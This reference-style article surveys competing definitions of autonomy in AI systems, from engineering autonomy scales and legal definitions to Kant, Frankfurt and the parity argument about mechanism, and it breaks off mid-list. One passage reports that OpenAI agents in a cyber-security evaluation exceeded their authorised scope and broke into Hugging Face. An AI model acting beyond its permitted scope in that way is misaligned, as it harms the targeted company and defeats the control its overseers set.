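# Autonomy in AI systems: competing definitions, and the argument that mechanism would rule out humans too

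## The terms and the argument in outline

Autonomy in artificial intelligence (AI) is the capacity of an artificial system to govern its own behaviour, but the field has no single definition. Engineers usually mean that a system can finish a task without someone directing each step. Philosophers usually also require that an agent set the goals or laws it acts on. Some biologists and cognitive scientists tie the word to living things, which build and repair themselves. Some critics hold that no mechanism can be autonomous, whatever it does. A well-known objection is that the human brain appears to be a mechanism too, so this view would also rule out human autonomy.

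Claude Code, a programming assistant from Anthropic, shows how widely the definitions can differ. It is a language-model agent, meaning software in which a language model (a program that learns from large amounts of text to produce likely continuations) repeatedly chooses actions, uses tools and reads the results. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reported that Claude Code was "working autonomously for longer", based on how long it ran before it finished, asked a question or the user interrupted it. At the 99.9th percentile, that time rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026.

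In *Critique of Agent Model*, Xing, Deng and Hou (2026) deny that language-model systems marketed as "coding agents", such as Claude Code, have "true autonomy". They judge a system by where its goals, identity, decision-making, self-regulation and learning come from, not by how long it runs. They count it as a genuine agent only if these structures lie within the system. In their view, a system only automates a prescribed task if engineers have assembled these structures around the model as scaffolding.

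Even a week-long run would not change that verdict. Anthropic measures operational independence, the capacity to carry out a task without step-by-step human direction. Xing and his co-authors require, among other things, goal autonomy, the capacity to select, form or revise the goals one acts on. Because these are different capacities, both claims about Claude Code can be true.

The same thing happened with OpenClaw, a personal assistant agent whose users gave it access to Moltbook, a social platform for AI agents. Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, counted agents as autonomous when they posted on their own regular timer rather than at a human's prompt. Greyling, writing in a newsletter, found "no true autonomy at scale" on the platform because the agents follow human-defined instructions. An agent can post on its own timer while following its owner's instructions.

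The related terms "agency" and "sentience" add to the confusion. Social Europe's *The Hugging Face Incident and the Future of Work* credits AI agents with a high degree of autonomy but not with agency, which it defines as the capacity to originate goals. Xing and his co-authors would count much of that capacity as autonomy. Samsonov (2026), in *Assigning agency to AI means surrendering your own*, objects to Claude by name, describing it as a software product that people mistake for a colleague or a sentient being. Sentience is separate from autonomy, since a system could run unattended all night without being sentient.

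### From cities to machines

The word "autonomy" joins the Greek *autós*, "self", and *nómos*, "law". Greek writers applied it to cities that lived under their own laws rather than those of a king or a stronger neighbour. Philosophers later applied it to persons, above all Immanuel Kant in the eighteenth century, who held that a will is autonomous when it gives itself its law through reason. The opposite is heteronomy, being governed by laws or goals from outside.

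When engineers adopted the word "autonomy", they kept the idea of "self" but largely dropped that of "law". *Autonomy*, a briefing from the University of Queensland's law school, distinguishes the two senses. In the philosophical sense, an autonomous entity establishes its own rules of conduct and follows them. In the engineering sense, an autonomous system senses its surroundings and acts on them in pursuit of certain goals without a real-time operator, but its designers and operators set the goals and rules. The same machine can therefore be autonomous to an engineer and heteronomous to a Kantian. The glossary of *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reflects this change of meaning when it explains autonomy as "self-action".

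In *Autonomy*, a chapter for a handbook on the ethics of AI, the philosopher Wheeler connects the two. He proposes that for machines, governance means control, as when a Watt governor keeps a steam engine at a steady speed, and self-governance means control over oneself or over some part of one's activity. The term has yet another use in biology. *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models* (2024) accepts that a single-celled organism regulates itself, but reserves self-governance for humans.

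### Five properties that people run together

People who deny that a machine is autonomous often say that it "just follows its programming". The phrase can refer to any of five properties, and a system can have some of them but not others.

A system is mechanistic if the lawful working of its physical parts wholly produces its behaviour. Mechanism is the thesis that this is so. A Geiger counter is mechanistic, since every click has a physical history: an atom decays, a particle ionises the gas in the tube, a current flows. On the usual reading of quantum physics it is not deterministic, because the laws give only a probability that the atom will decay in the next second. (Some rival readings restore determinism.)

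Determinism is the thesis that the complete state of the world at one time, with the laws of nature, fixes every later state. One can also call a single system deterministic if its present state fixes its later states so long as nothing disturbs it. A double pendulum, one rod swinging from the end of another, is deterministic in classical mechanics and yet unpredictable in practice, because its motion is chaotic. Suppose the first measurement of its position is off by a small amount δ₀. In chaotic motion the error grows roughly as

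δ(t) = δ₀e^(λt),

where λ is a positive number that expresses how fast neighbouring motions separate. A forecast that can tolerate an error of Δ is then good until about t = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ₀). The logarithm makes extra precision a poor bargain. If errors grow tenfold every second, a measurement a thousand times finer buys three more seconds.

A system is predictable to an observer who has enough information and computing power to say beforehand what it will do. Predictability does not require determinism. In standard quantum physics, nothing determines when a given radium atom will decay, but a physicist can state very accurately how much of a gram of radium will remain in a century, because the gram holds more than 10²¹ atoms. Everyday usage tends to ignore the observer. According to HIIG's *The age of machine autonomy?* (2023), an essay from a Berlin institute for internet research, "autonomous"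 has become a common label for computer systems that operate in unforeseeable ways, a standard that by itself would also make the double pendulum autonomous.

"Following a rule" can mean obeying a rule of conduct or conforming to a law of behaviour. A rule of conduct is an instruction that an agent can consult, obey or break, such as the rule that drivers stop at a red light. A law of behaviour is a regularity of nature that a system conforms to without consulting it and cannot disobey, as a falling stone conforms to the law of gravitation. A chess player may obey the rules at every move and still surprise her opponent, so following rules of conduct does not make anyone predictable.

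Finally, a system is programmed if it runs on instructions that someone wrote in advance. The solar system is mechanistic, and predictable enough for astronomers to forecast eclipses centuries ahead, but as far as we know nobody programmed it. A card-shuffling program that takes its random numbers from a radioactive source is programmed but not deterministic. Machine learning makes it harder to say whether a system is programmed, because the programmers of a language model write the procedure by which it learns but not its responses. HIIG contrasts automated systems, which follow detailed instructions that people wrote, with systems that abstract patterns from data and adapt to situations nobody planned for step by step.

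### The argument in numbered form

Somora, in a Slovak blog post whose title means "How AI agents work", gives a plain version of the case against machine autonomy. The language model, Somora, in *Ako fungujú AI agenti*, explains, is still a device for producing the most probable output, and the code around it creates all the magic of autonomy. A technology executive, Ramarao Kanneganti, told The New Indian Express' *Rogue AI more about man than machine* that the word can mislead because an agent "will follow our directions faithfully". Somora's point is about what the system is made of, Kanneganti's about whose instructions it carries out. Only Somora's leads towards the claim that mechanism excludes autonomy, which runs as follows:

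1. If parts that follow fixed rules wholly produce a system's behaviour, the system is not autonomous.
2. Parts that follow fixed rules wholly produce the behaviour of every AI system.
3. Therefore no AI system is autonomous.

Premise 1 is the mechanistic definition. It is only a partial definition, because it gives a condition that rules autonomy out without defining what autonomy is. The argument is valid, so anyone who accepts both premises must accept the conclusion. Improvements in AI systems' abilities would not count against it as long as the systems are still arrangements of such parts. Chance does not affect premise 2, provided that a rule assigning fixed probabilities to outcomes counts as a fixed rule.

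Much depends on the word "rules". If it means rules of conduct, premise 2 is false on its face, because a transistor has no precept to consult and no means of breaking one. If it means laws of behaviour, premise 2 is very plausible, but premise 1 then denies autonomy to anything whose behaviour comes wholly from parts obeying the laws of physics. The argument needs the same sense in both places, and it is the second sense that makes trouble for human beings. The trouble takes one further premise:

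4. Parts that follow fixed rules wholly produce the behaviour of every human being.

Premises 1 and 4 together imply that no human is autonomous. The parity argument is the reply that makes this point. Anyone who still wants to call humans autonomous must reject premise 1 or premise 4. Four responses are possible.

- Accept the conclusion for both. Neither machines nor humans are autonomous, and the ordinary belief that people govern themselves is a mistake. HIIG's essay leans this way in passing, remarking that machines lack autonomy in the human sense but that it is "also questionable whether humans are" autonomous.
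- Reject the definition. Autonomy depends on how a system's parts are organised and what the whole can do, so a mechanism may have it.
- Deny the premise about humans. Something in human thought or choice is not the product of rule-following parts. This saves premise 1, at the price of a large claim about the mind.
- Amend the definition. Mechanism alone does not exclude autonomy, but mechanism together with some further feature does, for instance an origin in someone else's design or the absence of life. The added feature then has to matter for some reason other than that machines have it and people lack it.

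Wheeler gives a detailed example of how to reject the definition. Following the philosopher Daniel Dennett, he notes that controlling something does not require controlling every cause that acts on it. A footballer who allows for the wind controls the free kick without controlling the wind. He then builds on an analysis by the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden, who treats autonomy as a matter of degree. On her account, a system is more autonomous the more its own past experience has shaped the mechanisms that direct its behaviour, the more those mechanisms arise from within rather than from an outside design, and the more the system can reflect on them and change them. Wheeler thinks machines can have all of these features, and that the same approach might ground human autonomy in biological mechanisms. He does not think Boden's conditions are enough for full autonomy, which he takes to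 require a life-plan of one's own. A defender of premise 1 will answer that Boden has described a complicated mechanism rather than autonomy. Neither side can settle that disagreement by pointing to its own definition, so much of the dispute depends on the reasons for preferring one definition to another.

### Compatibilism and incompatibilism

Philosophers have long debated a claim closely related to premise 1. Compatibilism is the view that free or autonomous action is possible if determinism is true, and incompatibilism is the view that it is not. Neither view implies that determinism is true, so incompatibilists can disagree about whether people act freely. Those who accept determinism conclude that nobody does, while those who are sure that people do act freely conclude that determinism is false.

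The views correspond only roughly to the responses to the numbered argument. A compatibilist will usually reject premise 1, since someone who thinks a fully determined action can be autonomous has little reason to think that rule-following parts prevent autonomy. But premise 1 is about mechanism, which doesn't require determinism. The Geiger counter, for example, is mechanistic but not deterministic. Proof that some events in the brain are truly random would therefore refute determinism but not premise 4.

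### Four test cases

A definition of autonomy is easier to judge by which systems it includes and excludes. A thermostat compares the temperature of a room with a set value and turns the heating on or off. It is a simple device, but Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told Scientific American that AI researchers have for decades viewed all systems as agents, though "some of them are very simple". A classic chess program looks ahead through possible moves and replies, scores the positions it reaches, and picks the move that does best against the strongest reply. It may beat the person who wrote it, but it never switches to a different game.

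The language-model agent works in a loop. Ordinary code sends the model a text containing the task, a list of tools and everything that has happened so far. The model returns either a final answer or a request to use a tool, such as a weather service. If it returns a request, the code runs the tool, adds the result to the text and calls the model again. As Somora describes it, the code also stops the loop after a set number of rounds, perhaps twenty, if the model still hasn't returned a final answer.

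The remaining case is a healthy adult human who is not under duress. These qualifications matter because illness or coercion can undermine a person's autonomy, as the University of Queensland notes of patients making medical decisions. Most people will find a definition too broad if it counts the thermostat as autonomous. Anyone defending a definition that excludes the healthy adult needs to explain why the standard example of autonomy was wrong.

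| | Mechanistic? | Deterministic? | Predictable? | Follows rules of conduct? | Programmed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Yes | Very nearly | Yes | No | A designer built in its one rule |
| Chess program | Yes | Yes, unless it uses random numbers | Often only by running it | Disputed: it applies the rules of chess but cannot break them | Yes, though some versions learn how to score positions |
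| Language-model agent | Yes | Not if it draws its words at random | In part | Disputed: it can depart from written instructions | The loop is; the model's responses come from training |
| Adult human | The point at issue in premise 4 | Unknown | In part | Yes | Not by any author of instructions |

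## Autonomy as acting without an operator

In engineering and law, "autonomous" usually describes a system that works without a person directing it. Definitions of this operational independence vary. Some require only that nobody steps in while the system runs. Others also require the system to sense its surroundings, keep working over time or learn from what happens. A thermostat therefore counts as autonomous under some definitions but not others.

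### Definitions from agent research

Many of the standard definitions date from the 1990s, when researchers building "software agents", programs that gathered information or filtered email on a user's behalf, had to explain how these differed from ordinary programs. In 1995, Pattie Maes of MIT's Media Lab defined autonomous agents as "computational systems that inhabit some complex dynamic environment", "sense and act autonomously" in it, and so "realize a set of goals or tasks for which they are designed". Such an agent needs a changing environment, a way to sense and alter it, and a purpose supplied by its designer. The definition is circular because it uses "autonomously" without explaining what acting autonomously means.

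In *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?* (1996), Franklin and Graesser compared Maes's definition with about ten others, often by asking whether a payroll program would satisfy them. They defined an autonomous agent as a system "situated within and a part of an environment". It senses its environment and keeps acting on it to further "its own agenda", and its actions affect what it senses later. Nobody else has to feed it input or interpret its output.

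The payroll program fails both because its output does not normally change what it reads next and because it runs once and then sits idle until someone starts it again. A spell checker that someone runs on a finished document fails for the same reasons, though one that corrects mistakes as a person types might qualify. A thermostat meets every condition. It runs continuously, and by heating the room it changes the temperature it will read a few minutes later. Franklin and Graesser accepted this result, remarking that "strange things sometimes happen at the extremes". The requirement that an agent have "its own agenda" is easy to meet, because they allow the agenda to consist of goals that another agent designed in.

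Nicholas Jennings and Michael Wooldridge, two other researchers of the period, centred their definition on independence. *Autonomy with regard to an Attribute* (Sanchis, 2007) reports that they required an agent to act without the direct intervention of humans or other agents, and to control its own actions and internal state. They too counted the thermostat as an agent, along with xbiff, a small program that tells a user when mail has arrived. Sanchis objects that even human beings do not control their internal state or all of their actions, so the condition, read strictly, would exclude them.

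Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* (1995) distinguished being an agent from being autonomous. It defined an agent as anything that one can view as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through effectors. Franklin and Graesser objected that this includes every program if input counts as perception and output as action. An agent is autonomous, in Russell and Norvig's sense, to the extent that it relies on its own experience rather than its designer's prior knowledge. Suppose two thermostats warm a house before breakfast without an operator. One turns on the heat at six o'clock because the manufacturer fixed the time, while the other uses several weeks of its own records of when the household gets up. Only the second has any autonomy by this definition, which concerns independence from the designer.

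Johnson and Verdicchio (2017) argue in *Reframing AI Discourse* that operating without human intervention is not enough for autonomy. They consider a program that prints the first hundred prime numbers. It needs no help once it starts, but its designer settled every step when writing the code. They therefore add that the system must choose its course of action while it runs, in response to its environment. Their main example is a program that buys shares in whichever company scores best on fixed criteria. If two companies tie, one version of the program asks its user to choose, while another takes the first in alphabetical order. The version that doesn't ask is more autonomous. Similarly, a garden-watering device with a humidity sensor is more autonomous than one on a timer, because its owners don't have to switch it off after rain or turn it on during a hot spell.

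### Independent of whom, and in what respect

These definitions disagree partly because they concern independence from different people. The Italian cognitive scientist Cristiano Castelfranchi has argued since the 1990s that this is unavoidable, because autonomy is a relation. An agent is autonomous from someone or something, with regard to something. *Autonomy for AGI* (Castelfranchi, 2012) distinguishes two kinds of autonomy. An agent has autonomy from its physical environment if it does more than respond automatically to stimuli, and it has social autonomy if it is independent of other agents who might influence, control or exploit it. A complete claim about social autonomy has the form "agent X is autonomous from agent Y with regard to goal B."

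A language-model agent may decide independently of its user which files to edit and in what order, but need the user's permission to publish the result. It may also depend on the company that trained the model for its abilities and on a data centre for its electricity. Castelfranchi also mentions "autonomy in believing", which requires independent sources of information. An agent that can read only what its user pastes into a window depends on that user for its facts, even if nobody interrupts it.

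The relational account also explains the disagreement about the agents on Moltbook, whose owners gave them instructions but did not control when they posted.

The distinction matters in practice when people delegate a task to an assistant, human or artificial. They don't want to supervise the work, but they still want the assistant to pursue their aims. Castelfranchi (1995), in *Guarantees for Autonomy in Cognitive Agent Architecture*, distinguished executive autonomy, roughly deciding how to reach a goal, from motivational autonomy, roughly having goals of one's own. Most buyers of software agents want plenty of executive autonomy but no motivational autonomy. The relational account has no threshold for how much independence makes a system autonomous without qualification.

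### Scales of autonomy

Many engineers grade systems by their degree of autonomy rather than classing them as autonomous or not. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces this practice to a ten-level scale that Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank devised in the 1970s for remotely controlled undersea vehicles. In the version that later became standard, the human does everything at level 1. At level 5 the computer carries out its own suggestion if the human approves, at level 6 the human has a limited time to veto it, and at level 10 the computer decides everything and ignores the human. Raja Parasuraman and colleagues later let the level vary by function, so one machine could gather information automatically but leave the decision to a person.

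The best-known descendant is the scale for cars from SAE International, an engineering society. It runs from 0, where the driver does everything, to 5, where the car needs no driver under any conditions. At level 2 the driver must stay engaged throughout. The car drives itself without help at level 4, but only under specified conditions.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without user involvement. The paper grades agents by the role left to the user, and illustrates the levels with a single agent whose model, tools and computer stay the same throughout. The user asks it for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022.

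1. As an operator, the user plans and does the research. The agent suggests search terms, summarises reports on request and completes lines of code.
2. As a collaborator, the user edits the agent's draft plan and divides the work with it. The user might analyse the data while the agent reads reports, and can take over the agent's part at any time.
3. As a consultant, the user gives advice. The agent leads the work and asks which literature to explore further. The user can comment, request changes or pause it, but may have no way to take over directly.
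4. As an approver, the user hears from the agent only when it can't or shouldn't proceed alone, for instance because a database requires a password. The agent chooses a format for the report and asks for a yes or no.
5. As an observer, the user can read a log of the agent's activity and press an emergency off-switch. The agent produces the entire report without accepting any other input.

Feng and colleagues use the example to argue that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. A very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before every action, while a simple one that runs calculations in the background all day has a lot. Other scales tie autonomy more closely to capability. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a review of definitions and benchmarks, notes that the levels of autonomy in a well-known framework by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues rise with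 the system's generality. Morris's scale names the AI's role, so its "consultant" is a machine that gives advice when a human asks, whereas in Feng's scale the consultant is the human.

Feng and colleagues propose an "assisted evaluation" to find an agent's level. The tester first runs the agent on a set of tasks without help. If it reaches a chosen success rate, it is at level 5. If it fails, a standby user offers approvals, then advice, then closer collaboration until the agent succeeds, and the least involvement that suffices determines the level. This test partly undoes the separation of autonomy from capability. An agent that never asks for help and fails half its tasks would be at level 5 by the definition, because its developers built it to run alone, but the test would place it lower because it needs help to pass.

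Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, define autonomy as the capacity to act without external direction or control. They treat it as one of four dimensions on which agents differ, along with efficacy (how much an agent can change its environment, and how consequential that environment is), goal complexity, and generality (the range of tasks it can handle). They adapt the SAE scale into six levels of autonomy, from A.0 (none) to A.5 (full). They rate ChatGPT-3.5 at A.2, the Go-playing program AlphaGo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet (a language model with access to tools) at A.3, and Waymo's self-driving car at A.4.

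AlphaGo and Claude therefore have equal autonomy but different profiles. AlphaGo affects only a simulated board, while Claude could act on the world through other software, so it scores higher on efficacy, goal complexity and generality. Separate scores make it easier to identify what worries people about an agent, which is often its reach rather than its independence. The dimensions still overlap somewhat. A system at A.1 can perform "a single automated task" on its own and one at A.2 can perform "a range" of them, so versatility affects the autonomy score even though generality has its own scale.

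A thermostat seems to belong at A.1 on Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale, one step from the bottom. In Feng's assisted evaluation it would reach level 5, the top, because it keeps the room at the set temperature without help. *Defining AI Agents* reports that fully autonomous agents are not yet in operation. That claim makes sense only if "fully" also covers a wide range of tasks or circumstances, because thermostats have done their job without human help for more than a century.

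### Independence granted and independence exercised

Developers have begun to measure how long agents work alone. Anthropic reported that the longest turn, or unbroken stretch of work, in every thousand on Claude Code had grown to over 45 minutes. But the median turn lasted about 45 seconds, and nearly every percentile below the 99th stayed roughly stable. After mid-January 2026 the longest turns became somewhat shorter, perhaps because the number of users had doubled and newcomers brought different work.

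Running time is a poor measure of independence, as Anthropic acknowledges, because a faster model finishes the same job sooner and so appears less autonomous. Counting human interventions comes closer to the definition. Among Anthropic's own staff, the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. Even this count needs careful interpretation. New users let Claude Code act without approving each step in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. But the experienced users also interrupted more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic attributes this to experienced users watching the work and stepping in when something goes wrong, instead of checking every action in advance.

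Anthropic also had Claude rate the autonomy of nearly a million individual tool uses by its customers' agents on a scale from 1 to 10. Automated checks that a computer system was still running properly, a job close to a thermostat's, were among the highest-scoring groups, with an average of 8.0. The ratings are Claude's general judgements, and Anthropic recommends using them only to compare actions with each other. Still, the result fits a measure of how little people are involved rather than how sophisticated the work is.

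These figures mix the independence that an operator grants with the independence that a system exercises. An operator grants independence through permissions, such as letting an agent edit files without approval, and the agent exercises it by acting without asking. Claude Code often exercises less independence than its user has granted. It stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and 35% of its stops were to offer the user a choice between approaches. An agent can also exercise more independence than anyone granted. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cyber-security evaluation exceeded their authorised scope and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The evaluation group METR reported in August that about 700 agents joined the attack.

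How much a system could do alone is different from how much it does alone in practice. Anthropic argues that its models could handle more autonomy than people give them. It compares their longest turns, which lasted 42 minutes at the time, with METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 could succeed half the time on tasks that take a person nearly five hours. Anthropic warns that the two numbers are not directly comparable, because METR's measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a person, not by how long the model runs. The gap between them is therefore weak evidence. The longest turns also grew steadily and did not jump with each new model, which is better evidence because it suggests that users were gradually handing over work that existing models could already do.

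The distinction also matters for Feng and colleagues' proposal that an outside body issue "autonomy certificates", each stating the highest level at which an agent may operate. The certificate records a permission, and to support it the body would have to run its own tests of the agent's behavior, which the proposed procedure includes. A change of tools or surroundings would invalidate the certificate, because the agent might then behave differently.

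### Legal definitions

Lawyers and armed forces need to know who made a decision, so their definitions of autonomy tend to specify which kinds of human involvement must be missing. Scherer (2016), in *Who's to Blame (Part 2)*, distinguishes three kinds in writings on weapons. Direction means fixing what the system will do, from its programming to orders about targets. Monitoring means observing it, and control means being able to intervene in real time. Operators of a Predator drone do all three, although the drone can fly in circles by itself if it loses its radio link. A fire-and-forget missile needs no steering after launch, but a person has already chosen the target, the timing and the method of attack. Scherer uses it as an example of a weapon that has little autonomy because humans direct it completely.

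US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in 2023, defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can "select and engage targets without further intervention" by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon may steer itself to a target, but it engages only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. A weapon that can choose targets without an operator still counts as autonomous if a supervisor can halt its attack. The directive does not require anything like understanding, whereas the British military has reserved "autonomous" for systems that can grasp higher-level intent.

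Article 3(1) of the European Union's AI Act (2024) defines an AI system as a machine-based system that operates with "varying levels of autonomy", may adapt after deployment, and infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. Recital 12, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, describes autonomy as some degree of independence from human involvement and some ability to operate without human intervention. Under the European Commission's guidelines of February 2025, only a system that works entirely through manual human operation lacks this independence. A system that needs a person to type in its input still has some if it generates the output by itself.

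Recital 12 also excludes systems that automatically carry out operations under rules that people alone have defined. The exclusion depends on the requirement that an AI system infer how to produce its outputs, not on a view that rule-following systems cannot be autonomous. An excluded program can still run without an operator. One example in the guidelines is a chess program that searches through possible moves and scores positions by a formula its programmers wrote. A program that has learned from data how to score positions can fall within the Act because its rules were not defined by people alone, even though a computer executes both programs by equally fixed rules.

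### The four test cases

Franklin and Graesser gave their own verdicts on thermostats and humans. The other entries in the table come from applying the wording of each definition to the four cases.

| | Thermostat | Chess program | Language-model agent | Adult human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maes | Doubtful: a room is hardly a complex environment | Doubtful: the board changes only when someone moves | Yes, for instance when it works on the web | Outside its scope, which is designed computational systems |
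| Franklin and Graesser | Yes | Yes during a game; no if it analyses one position and stops | Yes, while its loop runs | Yes |
| Russell and Norvig | No, unless it learns | No in the classic version; to some degree if it learned to score positions | To some degree | To a high degree |
| Johnson and Verdicchio | Yes, within a narrow scope | Yes, while it chooses a move | Yes, and more so the less it asks | Outside its scope, which is artefacts |
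| Feng and colleagues | Level 5 at its one task, if the scale applies to a device without an AI model | Level 5 while it chooses its moves | Any level, depending on its design | Outside its scope, which is AI agents |
| EU AI Act, as an AI system | No | No in the classic version | Yes | No |

Russell and Norvig's test is hardest to apply to the language-model agent. Most of what the model has learned comes from text other people wrote, which is neither its designer's knowledge nor quite its own experience. The agent also learns from the results of its tools during a task, but it may lose what it learned when the task ends unless the developers have given it a memory.

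All the scales are awkward to apply to humans. By analogy with Feng's levels, an employee who needs a signature for every purchase works at around level 4, and has no user at all on the weekend. The level describes an arrangement between people, as Castelfranchi's account would lead one to expect. But people usually consider a healthy adult autonomous on workdays and weekends alike, so operational independence is not what they usually have in mind.

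These verdicts don't depend on whether a system is deterministic. Johnson and Verdicchio's share-buying program could break a tie alphabetically or at random without asking its user. A developer can set a language model to always choose the most likely next word or to draw words at random, and neither setting changes the agent's permissions or the user's role. The definitions in the table refer to sensing, acting, learning and human involvement, but not to whether the same starting state always leads to the same result.

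Sanchis is an exception because he requires some nondeterministic choice. His test program travelled between computers on a network and recorded who had logged in. A deterministic component chose how it would travel, and a random component could then confirm the choice, replace it or end the run. He argues that without the random component the agent would be "a simple program", and that chance protects it from explicit or implicit commands. But a fixed rule can also protect an agent from commands. A hotel thermostat that ignores any setting above 21 degrees is quite independent of the guests, though it is deterministic.

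A common complaint is that this sense of autonomy is too weak if a thermostat can have it. Franklin and Graesser partly agreed, since they thought their class of agents was too large to be useful and suggested narrowing it with further properties such as learning, mobility or communication. Russell and Norvig's test already excludes the ordinary thermostat. But a weak definition is useful for many purposes. With a thermostat as much as with a robot, a building manager needs to know whether anyone will be present if the heating fails to switch off. The complaint is sound against anyone who concludes that a system governs itself as a person does just because it runs unattended.

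Operational independence also affects how people assign responsibility. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) gave about 160 British and American participants a fictional case in which an AI system steals money by hacking bank accounts. When the user had ordered the hacking, participants rated the user's causal role at 82 out of 100 and the AI's at 62. When the user had asked only for money and the AI chose the method, the ratings were 51 for the user and about 80 for the AI. In a third version the AI also chose the goal, and the ratings were 48 and 78, not significantly different from those in the second. The study used a single scenario, so it cannot show that goals never matter, but it suggests that letting a machine choose the means can be enough to shift much of the perceived responsibility onto it.

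## Autonomy as choosing one's own goals or laws

Many philosophers and some engineers require more of an autonomous agent than operational independence. Yamada (2025), in *Constitutive Components for Human-Like Autonomous Artificial Intelligence*, contrasts "weak autonomy", which covers only the choice of means, with "strong autonomy", which extends to goals and values. People who accept this distinction still disagree about whether an agent must invent a goal for it to be the agent's own, or whether it is enough to choose the goal from a given set or approve of it on reflection.

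### Kant's self-legislation

In *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Kant describes the will as a capacity to act according to the representation of laws, one that only rational beings have. A person considering borrowing money on a false promise can state the policy behind the act, which Kant calls a maxim, and ask whether she could will that everyone follow it. She could not, because nobody would believe such promises if everyone made them.

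Kant holds that the will is subject to the moral law because it can regard itself as the law's author. He argues that a law from any other source would bind only those with some interest in obeying it, such as hope of reward or fear of punishment, so a law that binds every rational being unconditionally must come from the rational will itself.

Heteronomy is therefore broader for Kant than obedience to other people. Someone who avoids lying because it would damage her reputation acts on a hypothetical imperative, "do this if you want that". Nobody has given her an order, but her rule depends on a desire that did not come from reason. If she holds that she ought not to lie even when lying would do her no harm, she acts on a categorical imperative. The "self" in Kantian self-legislation is a person's reason, not her desires. Someone who takes up sailing because she likes the sea has chosen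 her own goal but has not given herself a law in Kant's sense.

On the philosopher Christine Korsgaard's reading of Kant, a person who pays taxes to avoid a legal penalty acts heteronomously, while a person who pays because it is morally right acts autonomously. Thomas Hill reads Kant differently on this point, and *About the Groundwork* finds Kant's text too unclear to settle the disagreement.

Kant holds that a free will acts on laws of its own, and that a will that followed no law would be an absurdity. Following laws would therefore not by itself disqualify a machine from autonomy. To qualify, it would have to represent a law as valid for every rational being and act on it for that reason. However, Kant counts causation by physical forces as a kind of heteronomy, so someone who thinks that the mind is a mechanism cannot easily use his account to defend its autonomy.

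### Endorsing the desires one acts on

In the 1970s, Harry Frankfurt and Gerald Dworkin developed accounts of autonomy based on how a person's desires relate to one another, without relying on a moral law. Their approach fits the ordinary thought, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002) mentions, that a person can govern herself without being able to tell right from wrong. Sider's *Frankfurt's Compatibilism* defines the terms. A first-order desire is a desire to do something, and a second-order desire is a desire to have a certain first-order desire. A person's will is the desire that produces action. A second-order volition is the wish that a particular desire be one's will.

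Suppose Anna is addicted to a drug. She wants both to take it tonight and to stay clean. She also has a second-order volition, because she wants the desire to stay clean to be the one that moves her. If the craving wins, it is her will, but not the will she wants to have. Frankfurt concludes that her will is not free, even though nobody is forcing the drug on her. She exercises freedom of the will if she brings her will into line with her second-order volition, but not if the craving just fades by luck.

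Alternatively, Anna might not care which desire she acts on. Frankfurt calls such a person a wanton. She may reason skilfully about how to get the drug, but she doesn't govern herself, because she takes no view on whether to want it and so has no second-order volitions for her will to match.

Frankfurt wrote about free will, but philosophers have also used his account as a theory of autonomy. Dworkin defined autonomy as a capacity to reflect critically on one's first-order desires and to accept them or try to change them. He also cared about how the reflection came about. If a clinic hypnotised Anna into approving of her treatment, her desires would be in harmony, but Dworkin would deny that she had achieved this independently. *Disputing Autonomy* (2008) therefore classes Frankfurt's account as structural and Dworkin's as procedural.

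Both accounts face a regress. If Anna's craving does not count as her own until she endorses it, it is unclear why the endorsing desire counts as her own without a third desire that endorses it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Personal Autonomy* records two of Frankfurt's answers. He first appealed to a person's "decisive commitments", and later to her satisfaction with her motives, meaning that she feels no restlessness or resistance when they move her. The second answer stops the regress without adding another desire, though a thoroughly manipulated person might also feel no resistance.

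Theorists also disagree about whether the content of a person's values matters. Reath (1998) explains in *Autonomy, ethical* that some accept any values a person adopts on her own, while others require that she be able to revise her values in the light of reasonable ones. If Anna wholeheartedly approved of an addiction that was ruining her life, she could be autonomous on the permissive view. A theorist who requires reasonable values would treat her approval as a sign that something had gone wrong.

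Frankfurt's account doesn't require Anna to have invented her desires. Her body's chemistry may have produced the craving, and her upbringing the wish to resist it. The harmony between her desires can also have causes, which is why the account appeals to compatibilists.

### Choosing among top-level goals

In *Deterministic Autonomous Systems*, Covrigaru and Lindsay (1991) ask why people see a dog, or even a simple robot, as having a mind of its own, but not a computer that plays excellent chess. They propose that the difference lies in the kinds of goals a system has. They reject the explanation that the dog is unpredictable while the computer follows fixed laws, because on what they call the standard scientific view, dogs and people are also physical systems whose behaviour is deterministic in principle. They set quantum effects aside as probably irrelevant at the scale of animals and computers.

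They adapt a definition of goals from the AI pioneer Allen Newell. Let S be the set of all states the system could be in. A goal is then a pair

G = {s_c, S_f}, where s_c ∈ S, S_f ⊆ S and s_c ∉ S_f.

Here s_c is the current state and S_f is a set of final states, any of which would fulfil the goal. The last condition means that the system has not yet reached one of them. If the aim is to heat a room from 16 degrees to between 20 and 21, s_c is the state with the room at 16 degrees and S_f contains all the states in the target range. The goal ends once the room is warm enough. Two goals are equivalent if they have the same set of final states, wherever the system starts.

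Covrigaru and Lindsay sort goals by when they appear and where they come from:

- Built-in goals exist when the system starts its activities.
- Acquired goals appear after it has started.
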